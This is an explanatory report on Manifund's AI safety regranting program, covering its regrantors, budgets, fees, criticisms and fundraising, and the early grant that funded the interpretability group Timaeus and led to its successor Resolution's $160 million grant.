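# Manifund's regranting program and public grant marketplace for AI safety

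## What Manifund is and how a regrant works

Manifund is a US charity that passes donors' money to small projects, most of them in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Since July 2023 it has run a regranting program, in which it divides donors' money into budgets and assigns each budget to one person, a regrantor, who alone chooses which projects to fund from it. Each of these grants is called a regrant. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 regrants made by 22 regrantors to 201 projects by mid-2026, for a total of $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per regrant. Manifund also runs a public website where anyone can propose a project or help fund one, and it publishes the regrants there with the regrantors' reasons.

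### The other funders, and the wait after FTX

Five million dollars over three years is a small sum in this field. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder and mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grantmaking at $409 million over 232 grants, or about $1.8 million per grant, counting its two funds for AI and other catastrophic risks. Its staff usually find grantees through their own research rather than applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which for most of its history has distributed Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, recommended $34 million over 88 grants in the same year.

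Someone who needed $20,000 to try out a research idea was more likely to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pooled money from many donors and operated from 2017 until August 2026. It took applications at any time and for almost anything. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it made 263 grants worth $9.1 million, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Asya Bergal wrote the piece as she stepped down from chairing the fund, and she was frank about how far it had fallen behind.

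The LTFF was under strain before money ran short. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Reviewers read them for three to ten hours a week alongside their main jobs. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund. According to Bergal, this brought the LTFF more applications, made every decision harder because less money was available, and left at least one manager overwhelmed with the aftermath. The fund raised its bar to a level that 28% of its earlier 2022 grants would have missed, and put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that still cleared it.

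The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days, but some applicants waited much longer. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, and Bergal conceded that the fund could not reliably answer urgent requests in time. In a comment on a report from the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), one applicant described sending two emails over four months without getting a response. The applicant received a reply to the comment apologizing for the delay and the missed emails.

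### From a prediction market to a grantmaker

Manifund grew out of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions about the future. In 2022 Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, and his colleagues set up a charity, Manifold for Charity, so that users could turn their winnings into real donations. The FTX Future Fund gave it $500,000 to distribute. The circle of funders and founders was small, and the LTFF had itself paid Chen and his two co-founders $200,000 in early 2022 to build Manifold.

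In early 2023, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted to try impact certificates, which are tradable shares in a charitable project that pay out if a funder later rewards the result. Chen brought in a programmer, Rachel Weinberg, and they built the first version of the Manifund site in two weeks for a round of small forecasting projects. They then had little to do until the projects finished and Alexander could judge them.

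In that lull, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had just come from the Future Fund, asked whether Manifund would run a regranting program. The Future Fund had pioneered the model in 2022, distributing about $100 million over six months. Aschenbrenner also knew of a donor, whom Manifund's review of 2023 calls only "D" and says it was introduced to in May 2023. D wanted to give $1.5 million that year to regrantors D chose. Manifund could start quickly because it already had a website, a registered charity and a way of paying people. Chen had also seen the model from a recipient's side, since an offer from a Future Fund regrantor had led to Manifold's first investment round. The program launched publicly in July 2023, with about $2 million to give away in six months.

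### The path of one grant

One of the first year's regrants gave Miti Saksena about $42,000 for three months of research on two defences against epidemics: far-UVC light, which kills germs in the air, and metagenomics, which sequences all the genetic material in a sample to see what is in it. This grant was for biosecurity, not AI, but every regrant follows the same route.

A regrant begins when a donor gives to Manifold for Charity and says where the money should go. The donor can leave the split to Manifund, raise the budget of a regrantor they trust or, if the gift is large, nominate someone new. The donor has no further control, and Manifund's *Ways to give* rules out a veto over single grants on the ground that the extra coordination would take up everyone's time without making the grants much better. In this case the regrantor was Gavriel Kleinwaks, who worked on far-UVC at the health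 charity 1Day Sooner. Her $50,000 budget came from Manifund's own funds, which at the time were mostly a general grant from SFF.

Next the regrantor finds a project. Kleinwaks heard about this one from Joel Becker, another regrantor, who could not fund it himself because of a conflict of interest. She talked to Saksena and a colleague and learned that they hoped to submit a proposal to the British government by October. She then posted her write-up, the public explanation that accompanies every regrant. Manifund quotes her as explaining that biosecurity rarely offers cheap wins but this looked like one, that the deadline was close, and that the sum was small enough for her to cover alone.

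Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission. If it passes, they credit the money to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. People can also seek funding by posting a proposal on the site through Manifund's standing open call. Both regrantors and ordinary donors can fund these proposals. At the launch, Manifund (2023) said it expected to be most useful to people and organisations seeking between $1,000 and $200,000.

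In its launch post, Manifund expected most regrants to take less than two weeks once the recipient and the regrantor had talked. Two years later, Manifund (2025) said it could take under one week, when needed, from the regrantor's recommendation to money in the recipient's bank account. Comparing these figures with the LTFF's 29 days flatters Manifund, because the LTFF counted from the arrival of a stranger's application and included the people it turned down, while Manifund counts from a point when a regrantor is already interested. Manifund's figures are also promises about what the system can do, not averages of past performance. Still, the promise is what matters to a grantee with an October deadline, and the LTFF was warning applicants at the time that it might not be able to meet their deadlines.

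### What the charity may fund, refuse and charge

Manifold for Charity is a 501(c)(3), the ordinary form of US charity. Such a charity may pay individuals and companies as long as the money serves a charitable purpose, but it may not support political campaigns. Manifund therefore funds registered charities and individuals, considers companies after due diligence, and refuses to make political donations. By 2025 it also generally refused to fund lobbying. When regrantors and donors put about $40,000 into Lantern Bioworks, a company developing a bacterium to prevent tooth decay, Manifund structured the payment as an investment rather than a gift.

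Manifund's legal structure may matter nearly as much as its regrantors. A US donor who gives $10,000 to an independent researcher gets a tax deduction if the money goes through Manifund, but not if it goes directly to the researcher. Many wealthy donors also keep money in donor-advised funds, which are accounts for money already set aside for charity. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* argues that many of the best regrants pay for travel, career changes, lone researchers and very young organisations. These recipients don't have charity status, so to receive money from a donor-advised fund they first need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that takes in the money and pays it out for them.

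Manifund has an interest in saying its service is needed, but a competitor's experience supports the claim. In *Closing the LTFF*, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund explains that grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the fund's parent organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. These limits began to affect which grants he would even consider, and he gives this as one reason why he and his colleagues stopped.

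Manifund can veto any regrant for any reason. In its earlier rules, it promised to defer strongly to regrantors. In its 2025 rules, it expects only to defer often, and it describes regrantors as people who recommend grants, which Manifund then reviews and pays. The newer wording is closer to the law, since a US charity like Manifund has to keep control of its own spending. Manifund says it turned down two recommendations at the end of 2023 because regrantors had offered more money than their pot held, and that it would have approved both at another time. It looks more closely at grants to projects the regrantor is involved in, and it generally does not let regrantors pay their own salaries.

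Large donors pay a 5% fee on top of what they give, so providing regrantors with $100,000 costs $105,000. Manifund defends the fee as a test, reasoning that if donors don't think its work is worth 5%, that is a useful sign that it should stop. This is a weak test because the fee alone would hardly pay Manifund's staff of about two. On $2 million a year it brings in at most $100,000, and in its review of 2023 Manifund was asking for separate donations to cover salaries. The fee doesn't pay for grantmaking time either, as all the regrantors were volunteers at launch.

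### The case for letting one person decide

Manifund's case for regranting is that well-placed individuals, such as researchers at an AI company or a small institute, know which junior colleagues are good and which of them are about to run out of money. Because these individuals already have a budget, they can offer a grant before anyone applies, and they can keep giving advice and introductions afterwards. Staff at a large funder, each responsible for hundreds of grants, seldom have time for that. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023) argued that central grantmakers' time had become the bottleneck and that giving budgets to other people would relieve it, but Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, did not fund Manifund.

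Deciding alone also changes which projects get money. Ozzie Gooen, who had served on the LTFF, explained in the comments on the launch post that the fund's managers score each proposal and fund those whose average reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 6 out of 10, a proposal that three managers score at 9, 4 and 4 averages 5.7 and gets nothing, while one that all three score at 6 gets funded. If each manager had their own budget, the one who gave the first proposal a 9 would fund it. Manifund considers this an advantage of its model because it allows hits-based giving, the idea that a few large successes can justify many failures. A committee tends to filter out the odd proposals that are supposed to produce those successes.

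The manager who gave the 9 may know something the others do not, or may just be wrong. Overrated projects therefore get funded more easily when the keenest manager decides than when the scores are averaged. Gooen thought he made better grants in a team, though he agreed that voting was overkill for many small ones. Chen replied that he would favour speed below roughly $20,000, and that scoring made sense for grants above some size, perhaps $100,000.

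In practice the two systems were closer than this suggests. Bergal reports that by 2023 a single manager was evaluating most LTFF applications, with her as the second reviewer. The LTFF's managers were also part-time experts with other jobs, just like regrantors, and relying on such people was part of the fund's rationale. But the LTFF had committed to answering everyone who applied, while regrantors have no queue of applications they must answer. This probably explains more of Manifund's speed than its software does, and it means that only projects a regrantor wants to fund benefit from that speed.

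By 2026, other funders were also making quick decisions. The training organisation BlueDot Impact took five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000, and about 40 people each held budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 under SFF's fast-grant scheme. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) therefore emphasises speed less and the number of grantmakers more. It argues that every grantmaker has a limited view, so the first $100,000 that a well-connected newcomer gives away will often do more good than the last $100,000 from a professional who has already funded the best projects they found. It is also easier to give budgets to 20 more people than to hire and train 20 more staff, which matters if employees of AI companies are about to give away a great deal of money.

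A newcomer's first $100,000 does more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000 only if it goes to projects the professional would have missed or refused. If Coefficient Giving would have paid anyway, the regrant only saves a very rich funder some money. Manifund therefore tells regrantors to look for "local, small & fast" grants, meaning grants within their own network, to groups that have raised less than about $1 million, and for needs that cannot wait for a yearly round.

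Relying on regrantors' local knowledge also has drawbacks. One former LTFF manager, commenting on Bergal's essay, had grown sceptical of money that moved mainly within existing social circles and with little supervision, especially after FTX, and wanted full-time managers with more support. By contrast, Bergal, who also knew the fund from the inside, had listed turning it into a set of independent regrantors as one possible fix. A commenter on Manifund's launch post argued that regranting is supposed to be good at finding unknown projects, but regrantors who all know the same people will find the same ones. Chen agreed that the first group was "extremely US/Bay Area-centric" and asked for applicants from elsewhere. By 2025 Manifund was calling who gets a budget the most important choice that it and its donors face.

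## The regrantors, their budgets and their donors

In 2023 Manifund and a donor, D, each chose some of the regrantors. D, who funded most of the first year's regrants, nominated five people, with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund thought five people were too few for much discussion or variety, so it chose eleven more and gave them budgets of about $50,000 each. By 2025 there was a single group of regrantors, with budgets starting at $100,000.

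| Year | Regrantors and where they worked | Budget each | Total | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chosen by D | Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume (the AI company Anthropic), Adam Gleave (FAR AI, a research non-profit), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Leopold Aschenbrenner (formerly the FTX Future Fund) | Up to about $400,000 | $1.4 million | D |
| 2023, chosen by Manifund | Marcus Abramovitch (AltX, a crypto trading fund), Isaak Freeman (student at Berkeley), Ted Suzman (ARC Evals, which tests AI models), Renan Araujo (the think tank Rethink Priorities), Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg (Manifund), Nuño Sempere (forecaster), Joel Becker (AI evaluation), Gavriel Kleinwaks (1Day Sooner), Ryan Kidd (MATS, which trains AI safety researchers), Zvi Mowshowitz (writer) | About $50,000 | $400,000 | Manifund's own funds, mainly from SFF |
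| 2024 | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind), Ryan Kidd, Adam Gleave, and probably others | $225,000 to $250,000 for these three | About $1.3 million (estimate) | Unknown |
| 2025 | Announced: Neel Nanda, Joel Becker (METR, formerly ARC Evals), Gavin Leech (Arb Research), Richard Ngo (independent), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception), Thomas Larsen (AI Futures Project), Lauren Mangla (Constellation, a research centre), Lisa Thiergart (SL5 Task Force), Aidan O'Gara (the grantmaker Longview), Tamay Besiroglu (the startup Mechanize). Also active: Ryan Kidd, Marcus Abramovitch, Austin Chen, Ethan Perez (Anthropic), Alexandra Bates | $100,000 or more | $2.25 million raised | Not named |

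### Piecing together the lists

Fourteen people had budgets at the launch. Over the following months, Manifund opened applications and accepted Kidd, Araujo, Becker and Sempere. A regrantor known as Qualy the Lightbulb withdrew for personal reasons, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. Manifund's review of the year gives final counts of five and eleven but no full list of names. The first sixteen people on Manifund's list of regrantors fit those counts, and the review mentions all of them except Suzman and Mowshowitz.

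The best evidence for 2024 is the ledger on each regrantor's public Manifund page, though its dates are only rough. The ledgers show a deposit of $250,000 for Neel Nanda, who leads a DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models. They also show $250,000 for Ryan Kidd, five times Kidd's budget of the year before, and $225,000 for Adam Gleave. Joel Becker's and Marcus Abramovitch's pages show no new budget that year. Hubinger was probably still active, because Manifund dates the last of the grants he and Becker made to the newsletter ChinaTalk to August 2024, and Becker's own grants had stopped months earlier.

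Longterm Wiki, a reference site, has a fuller list for 2024 on its *Funding Program* page, but it is probably the 2025 list under the wrong year. The largest of its thirteen budgets are $350,000 and $200,000. Longterm Wiki's *Manifund Regranting Program* page, which holds a copy of Manifund's own page from March 2026, lists the same two amounts beside Nanda and Becker, whose ledgers show that they received them in 2025. The site's automated check also gives the total of the thirteen budgets as about $1,575,000, but they add up to $1,750,000.

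The site's separate total of $1.4 million for 2024 may still be about right. *Regranting in 2026* puts Manifund's regranting budget to date at $5.2 million. Subtracting $1.8 million for 2023 and $2.1 million for 2025 leaves about $1.3 million for 2024. This estimate is rough because some of the 2023 money went back to Manifund unspent and may have paid for 2024 budgets.

The 2025 group is better documented. Manifund announced ten regrantors and said it was looking for more. Seven of the ten made regrants in the cycle that ran from spring 2025 to mid-2026, and Manifund's dashboard shows none from Thiergart, O'Gara or Besiroglu. Five people outside the announcement also gave substantial sums, which brings the total to twelve. The dashboard lists fourteen regrantors because it includes Sempere and Freeman, who gave only about $100 each. Manifund, however, says that thirteen regrantors gave away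 $2 million.

The dashboard counts 22 regrantors over all years, but the table lists 27. The dashboard may leave out regrantors who never made a grant. Excluding Thiergart, O'Gara and Besiroglu leaves 24 names. Manifund says some of its 2023 choices were inactive, and if two of them never made a grant, the count would be 22. It is unclear which two those would be, so this is only a plausible explanation.

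### Busy regrantors and a rush in December

In the comments on Manifund's launch post, Ozzie Gooen warned that regrantors might not spend much of their money, because finding good groups to fund is hard work. Chen replied that this was one of his top concerns. Some regrantors had received their budgets a few weeks earlier, and grants were coming more slowly than he had expected.

Gooen turned out to be right about the big budgets. D had chosen people with strong credentials and good judgement, but Manifund found that such people are busy and concluded that even $400,000 was too little to justify spending much of their time looking for grants. They made fewer grants than the regrantors with $50,000 budgets and took less part in discussions with other regrantors. Hubinger was the exception, making nine grants to technical AI safety projects. Manifund rewarded him by adding $50,000 to his budget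 in the summer of 2023 and gave Abramovitch the same increase.

The ledgers show that some regrantors gave away far more of their budgets than others. Abramovitch received $100,000 in 2023, gave nearly all of it to eight projects and returned $1,051. Gleave received $400,000 and gave $35,530 to two projects. Manifund took back the remaining $364,470 in 2024.

Until the last couple of weeks of 2023, Manifund expected much of D's money to go unspent. Then Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave sent in several late recommendations, which led to the two refusals for lack of money. Manifund apologised to both applicants, fearing it had raised their hopes.

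Manifund could run out of money in this way because it had promised more than it had. Five budgets of $400,000 come to $2 million, but the pool for D's group was $1.4 million. The smaller budgets came to about $550,000 against a pool of $400,000, and Manifund says it had planned for some people in this group to drop out. Overpromising works as long as enough regrantors stay inactive, but it fails when several hurry to spend before the same deadline. It may also explain why the review describes Gleave as having used his remaining budget, although $364,470 was left on his ledger. Manifund may no longer have had the money to cover that balance, or it may have refused his late recommendation.

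Manifund blamed the rush on budgets that expired at the end of the year. The best opportunities probably didn't all appear in late December, so the regrantors could probably have found slightly better projects earlier or paid the same ones sooner. The uncertainty affected small budgets too. Abramovitch put his last $16,650 into a study of how the public responds to different ways of presenting effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He said he hadn't known how to spread his budget over the months or whether he would get more, and he asked readers not to read anything into the odd amount.

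Late grants could still fund good projects. In January 2024 Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a project that paid consultants to write questions testing whether an AI model has dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons. Judging by the date, it was probably one of the December recommendations. Manifund now lists it among its best regrants because the questions became a standard test for methods of removing such knowledge from models. In that case the rush mainly caused delay, apart from the two refusals.

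D reviewed the program in September 2023, judged the regrants somewhat better than expected, and was open to renewing the program. Much of the money had not yet gone out, so D's judgment covers only the earlier grants.

Manifund rated its work with D's group 7 out of 10 and its work with the smaller regrantors 8. In the same review, it admitted that it found the quality of grants hard to judge because the program relied on people who knew more than it did. The ratings seem to reflect how active the regrantors were more than what their grants achieved. Manifund was pleased that it had bet on people with little record of grantmaking, which it called "hits-based delegating", and that some of them had worked hard to start grants and help recipients.

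The review's counts make the regrantors look less enterprising than this praise suggests. D's group initiated five grants and supported fifteen, while the smaller regrantors initiated eleven and supported 41. So regrantors mostly added money to projects that someone else had found or that had come in through the open call. That can be useful, because one regrantor's money often isn't enough. But part of the argument for regranting is that regrantors discover projects nobody else would fund, and these sixteen regrantors initiated only sixteen grants in half a year.

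### What Manifund looks for

By the time it announced the 2025 group, Manifund had written down its criteria for regrantors. It wants people with taste, meaning a record of spotting good people or projects before others do, and it compares the job to angel investing and hiring. It also wants people with time, ideally at least five hours a month to talk to grantees and write up grants. A job that brings in leads helps, and managers have such jobs more often than researchers. The time criterion looks like a response to the trouble with D's busy nominees.

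Manifund also tries to choose regrantors from different cities, research fields and kinds of organisation, including rival AI companies. It mostly avoids people who already make grants or can easily persuade a philanthropist to fund a project, because giving them a budget makes less difference.

These aims conflict. The people with the best evidence of taste have usually had some success, so they tend to be busy and to know people with money. Manifund made an exception for O'Gara, who was already a grantmaker at Longview. It reasoned that Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000 and may not want to endorse some projects publicly, so he could use a separate budget for smaller and riskier ones. The dashboard shows no regrants from him in that cycle, so there is little evidence of whether the exception was worthwhile.

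Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, written for its 2026 recruiting, relaxes both conditions. It still suggests five hours a month but says that quite busy people can be great regrantors if their jobs bring them good opportunities. It also welcomes professional grantmakers because they come across projects too small, odd or off-topic for their employers.

Manifund also wants regrantors who make good grants to get larger budgets. Kidd's rise from $50,000 to $250,000 fits this aim, as does Becker's from $50,000 in 2023 to $200,000 in 2025. The 2024 deposits fit it less well, since Gleave got a new $225,000 after spending less than a tenth of his first budget, while Becker and Abramovitch, who had used theirs, got nothing that year. Perhaps the donors behind the 2024 money had their own preferences. Nanda also spent slowly at first, and had given away about $117,000 of his 2024 money when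 the next $250,000 arrived.

Manifund also draws regrantors from among its own grantees. Thiergart, Besiroglu and Hobbhahn had all worked on projects or for organisations that received regrants. Perez's research program received $400,000 in 2023, and he got a $125,000 regranting budget in 2025, according to the ledger on his Manifund page. Manifund compares this to successful startup founders becoming investors in other startups. The practice lets Manifund see how someone works before trusting them with a budget. But it also means that getting a grant from the network is a good way to join it, so people outside the network are at a disadvantage both in getting grants and in becoming regrantors.

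### Objections to the first group

The sharpest criticism of the 2023 choices concerned two of the $50,000 budgets, which Manifund had given to its founder, Chen, and its engineer, Weinberg. An anonymous commenter on the launch post identified Weinberg as Chen's girlfriend, described her as young and inexperienced in grantmaking, and asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Chen replied that they had married the month before. He said he had first hired her for six weeks, after checking with the charity's advisers and with Scott Alexander, for whom she was building the site.

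Chen defended both budgets because he thought he and Weinberg would build a better website for regrantors if they had to make regrants themselves. Weinberg was less comfortable, and wrote that she had initially told Chen she didn't want a budget and that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker. But she had already used the experience to improve the questions regrantors answer in their write-ups and the way the site displays projects that need money. She added that the $50,000 would otherwise have sat in a bank account.

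Several commenters accepted the need for testing but thought $10,000 would have been enough. One suggested that amount would be a good trial for any new grantmaker. Chen answered that $10,000 pays one person for a month or two, which amounts to a single regrant. That is a fair point about how few decisions $10,000 allows, but it doesn't show that both of them needed $50,000.

Another commenter argued that only the anonymous donor, D, really had standing to object, and Chen said he had told D in advance. But D's money mainly paid for the five large budgets, so D's consent doesn't fully settle the matter. The $50,000 budgets came mostly from SFF's general grant. Recipients can decide how to spend a general grant, so Manifund was probably within its rights. Still, it is awkward that the people who decided who should get a budget were among those who got one.

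Chen pointed out, correctly, that staff at other grantmakers in the field also make grants themselves, but Manifund's case for regranting rests on letting well-placed people outside the organisation choose. Chen still had a budget in the 2025 cycle and used it to make about thirty small grants worth roughly $90,000 in total. Weinberg has since left for Constellation. Manifund lists her among the past regrantors it would like back and notes that she is married to Chen.

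The commenter who worried that the regrantors would all know the same projects also noted that none seemed to be from Africa or Latin America, and few from Asia. He wanted more women, more people from the humanities and perhaps a regrantor who was sceptical of the whole approach. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect" on what he funded. He thought that a group needs people who know of different opportunities and think differently, and that Manifund had done a decent job of that.

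His reply suggests that his contacts had little to do with where he lived, which is what the critic was worried about. But if a regrantor in Latin America makes the same grants as one in San Francisco, adding countries to the list would not solve the problem. Manifund's staff took the criticism more seriously than he did. They were disappointed to have so few regrantors even from Britain, the other main centre of effective altruism, and attributed this to being based in San Francisco and knowing more people there. Another commenter defended them, arguing that almost anyone starting a project recruits from their own contacts and that a blind application process would have its own drawbacks.

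The 2025 group had stronger links to London, through Nanda and Hobbhahn, whose organisation is based there. Its members still worked on AI, mostly in AI safety. In its 2026 recruiting list, Manifund still says it could use more people from different fields, countries and age groups.

### Why money was the main constraint

In its review of 2023, Manifund called fundraising for regrantors the main constraint on the program. Although people with $400,000 budgets had trouble spending them that year, D had given money for particular people, and the other candidates depended on whatever Manifund could spare. In its application to Open Philanthropy, Manifund described a waitlist of qualified regrantors and about one strong new application a week. It proposed to give new regrantors between $50,000 and $400,000 each, increase the budgets of those who did well, and hire a full-time grantmaker to assess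 both grants and regrantors.

Open Philanthropy declined to fund Manifund, as did Lightspeed, a fast grant round that the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure ran in 2023. Open Philanthropy already had its own grantmakers, and Manifund was asking it to pay for outsiders to do similar work. The refusals left Manifund heavily dependent on one donor, D, who supplied $1.5 million of the $2.22 million that people and institutions deposited with it in 2023, or about two-thirds.

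Manifund had hoped that good regrants would persuade other donors to add to regrantors' budgets. About forty individuals gave a total of $95,000 through the open call in 2023, but very little of it went to regrantors. Becker's ledger, for example, shows a single outside gift of $1,000 that autumn. Donors who were willing to read proposals on a public website apparently preferred to choose projects themselves. Regranting is a better fit for people who don't want to choose, but they have less reason to visit the site.

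Manifund thought it might find new donors among technology founders and financial traders. It admitted in the review that it had talked about looking beyond the usual effective altruist donors but had not seriously tried, and had had little success. Chen spent only about half his time on Manifund that year, and Weinberg was its one full-time employee, so they had limited time for fundraising alongside building the site and screening grants.

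By the 2025 announcement, Manifund had raised $2.25 million, 1.5 times D's original gift. The dashboard lists the regrantors' budget for that cycle as $2.1 million, and Manifund's 5% fee might account for most of the difference. Manifund now pitched the program to people who earn well, give away at least $50,000 a year and worry about AI but don't know the field. It offered them a regrantor as a kind of part-time program officer, who could keep a full-time job in AI safety while looking for grants to make.

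Manifund set a minimum target of $2 million for 2026 and hoped for $5 million, partly from employees of AI companies who would fund their own regranting budgets. Other donors have also begun adding to regrantors' budgets, as Manifund had hoped in 2023. In the second half of 2026, two users of the site added $29,000 to Nanda's budget, and a third gave $10,000 to Kidd's and $7,500 to Abramovitch's.

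## Timaeus: first money for a new research group

When Manifund asks donors to fund its 2026 regranting budgets, the first success it lists is a grant from August 2023. Four regrantors gave about $143,000 to Jesse Hoogland, a former physicist, and three colleagues who wanted to test a new way of studying how neural networks learn. They soon named their group Timaeus. In 2026 it merged into a larger organisation, Resolution, which then received $160 million. Manifund now argues that this grant alone makes all its regranting so far worthwhile.

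### A six-month test of an idea

A neural network starts as a large set of random numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them in small steps until the network performs well. Interpretability researchers try to determine what computations a network has learned, usually by examining it after training. Hoogland's team wanted to watch the computations form. They suspected that networks acquire most of their internal structure in phase transitions, fairly abrupt changes comparable to water freezing. If so, researchers could focus on a limited number of moments in training, which might be much easier than analyzing a large finished network all at once. The team called this approach developmental interpretability.

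They used singular learning theory, the mathematics of models where many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had proposed applying it to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The other two members of the team were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden. The research plan came out of a conference on the subject that the team had run earlier in 2023, with about 40 people attending in person and 140 online.

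Hoogland's proposal on Manifund covered the first phase of that plan. The team would finish analysing a toy network whose workings other researchers had already explained, and then turn to induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They would also look for transitions during the training of several other networks with known structure, examine each network at those transitions, and compare what they found with its final structure. Starting with known cases was sensible because the team could check its answers. The plan also included a confidential study of the risk that the research would speed up AI capabilities.

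The team thought six months would be enough to learn whether the approach was viable, and predicted concrete new alignment techniques within two years. They had no other funding yet, but had asked SFF and Lightspeed to support a somewhat broader version of the project.

### Four regrantors, one of them an expert

Hoogland posted the proposal through the open call, but his largest backer, Evan Hubinger, had already mentored him at the training program MATS and knew the work of others on the team. According to Manifund, Hubinger gave $100,000 before the other regrantors contributed and wrote that he believed the team was "quite capable of tackling this problem".

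Rachel Weinberg also liked the project. As Manifund reported that summer, she considered a contract that would pay donors a bonus if the project missed its funding target. Instead she offered to add 10% to other people's contributions, and Hubinger accepted. Marcus Abramovitch gave $10,000 and Ryan Kidd $20,000. The total came to $143,200, which suggests Weinberg gave about $13,000, close to 10% of what the other three gave.

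Hoogland had estimated that a paper would cost $40,000, roughly a year of a research assistant's time, so Kidd explained that his $20,000 would pay for half of one. Hoogland and Murfet had told him they needed more money within a week to hire another assistant, and Open Philanthropy and SFF seemed slower or more reluctant. Because the team could name what they would lose by waiting, this is better evidence that Manifund's speed matters than its general promises about payment times are.

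Kidd had read several posts and watched several talks but still felt he did not entirely grasp the research direction, and Abramovitch wrote that he was not equipped to assess singular learning theory. They backed the project because of the people, the low cost of the research and, in Kidd's case, partly Hubinger's endorsement. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Manifund's 2025 review of its past grants, Jesse Richardson counts support from several regrantors as further evidence that a project deserves money. That evidence is modest here, because at least two of the four regrantors relied on other people's view of the science.

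Richardson also considers this grant the ideal use of regranting, because Hubinger had worked with Hoogland and knew he was worth funding. Critics of funding within social circles worry about such close ties. Hubinger later advised Timaeus, Kidd helped run the program that had trained Hoogland, and Abramovitch said he might hire van Wingerden as a consultant. The people involved disclosed these ties, and the grant would probably have been much smaller without Hubinger's connection to Hoogland.

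### From $143,000 to $160 million

The team announced Timaeus in October 2023, and later that autumn SFF gave it $455,000, according to Manifund (2026). Richardson and Abramovitch both put the SFF grant at $500,000, perhaps rounding. Abramovitch then ruled out giving Timaeus more Manifund money for the time being. Because a larger funder had taken over, he could spend his budget elsewhere, which is what a small early funder hopes for.

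Timaeus had less success when it returned to Manifund in 2024. It asked for $670,000 to apply its methods to safety problems, such as finding hidden backdoors in AI models, and received $80,680, according to its *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. Since October 2023 it had raised $800,000 from Manifund, SFF, the LTFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, enough to last until January 2025. Adam Gleave supported the new request and admired how quickly the team had worked. But he had not evaluated the research in depth, and he was wary of elegant theories of neural networks because he had seen others that explained little.

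Larger funders kept the group going. Hoogland lists SFF, Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025.

In June 2026, Timaeus and the institute's Alignment Team announced that they were forming a non-profit, first called Sequent and then Resolution. Four of the seven founders that Resolution lists came from Timaeus: Hoogland, Murfet, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. The other three came from the institute and include its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Before anyone trains a very powerful AI, Resolution wants to have theoretical reasons to be confident that it will be safe. It plans to automate much of the research with AI and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

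The following month Resolution announced its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which was confirmed six weeks after their first conversation. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calls it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The base grant includes a small regranting budget, so Resolution may pass some of the money on as regrants, which is how Timaeus got its first funding.

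### What the researchers found

Timaeus concluded that developmental interpretability was viable, though its findings differed somewhat from its original guess. The researchers detected phase transitions in simple models. Larger models changed less sharply but still passed through distinct stages. Richardson's claim that research has validated the key insight about phase transitions is slightly stronger than the group's own account.

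The group's main tool is a number called the local learning coefficient, usually written λ. A network's error, or loss, is like the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights. Training moves the network downhill into a valley. The wider the valley, the more researchers can alter the weights without changing the network's behaviour much.

The coefficient, λ, describes how narrow the valley is. For a small tolerance ε, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's loss is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If λ is 2, halving the tolerance leaves a quarter of the volume, and if λ is 5, it leaves about 3%. A network with a higher λ needs more precise settings and counts as more complex under the theory.

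The researchers used this tool to find stages of training in which the loss changed only slightly while λ fell substantially. Someone watching only the loss would have missed that the network was changing how it computed its answers.

They later adapted the coefficient to single parts of a network and to particular kinds of data. In a language model with 3 million weights, they tracked how the attention heads, which carry information between words, took on different roles. Some induction heads had partly specialised in computer code. In *38.2*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) interviewed Hoogland about using the refined coefficient to find a new circuit, a set of components that work together on one task.

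The practical results are thinner. In August 2026 Hoogland reported on the four projects for which Timaeus had sought money in 2024:

- The team never built its backdoor detector, although another researcher succeeded with a closely related method.
- It did not do the planned study of jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training.
- It left its main work on testing models unpublished, partly because others had reached some of the same ideas, and put some of the rest into a later paper.
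- Its work on why training favours simple solutions led to a position paper and to further research on correcting biases in the models that companies use to train other models.

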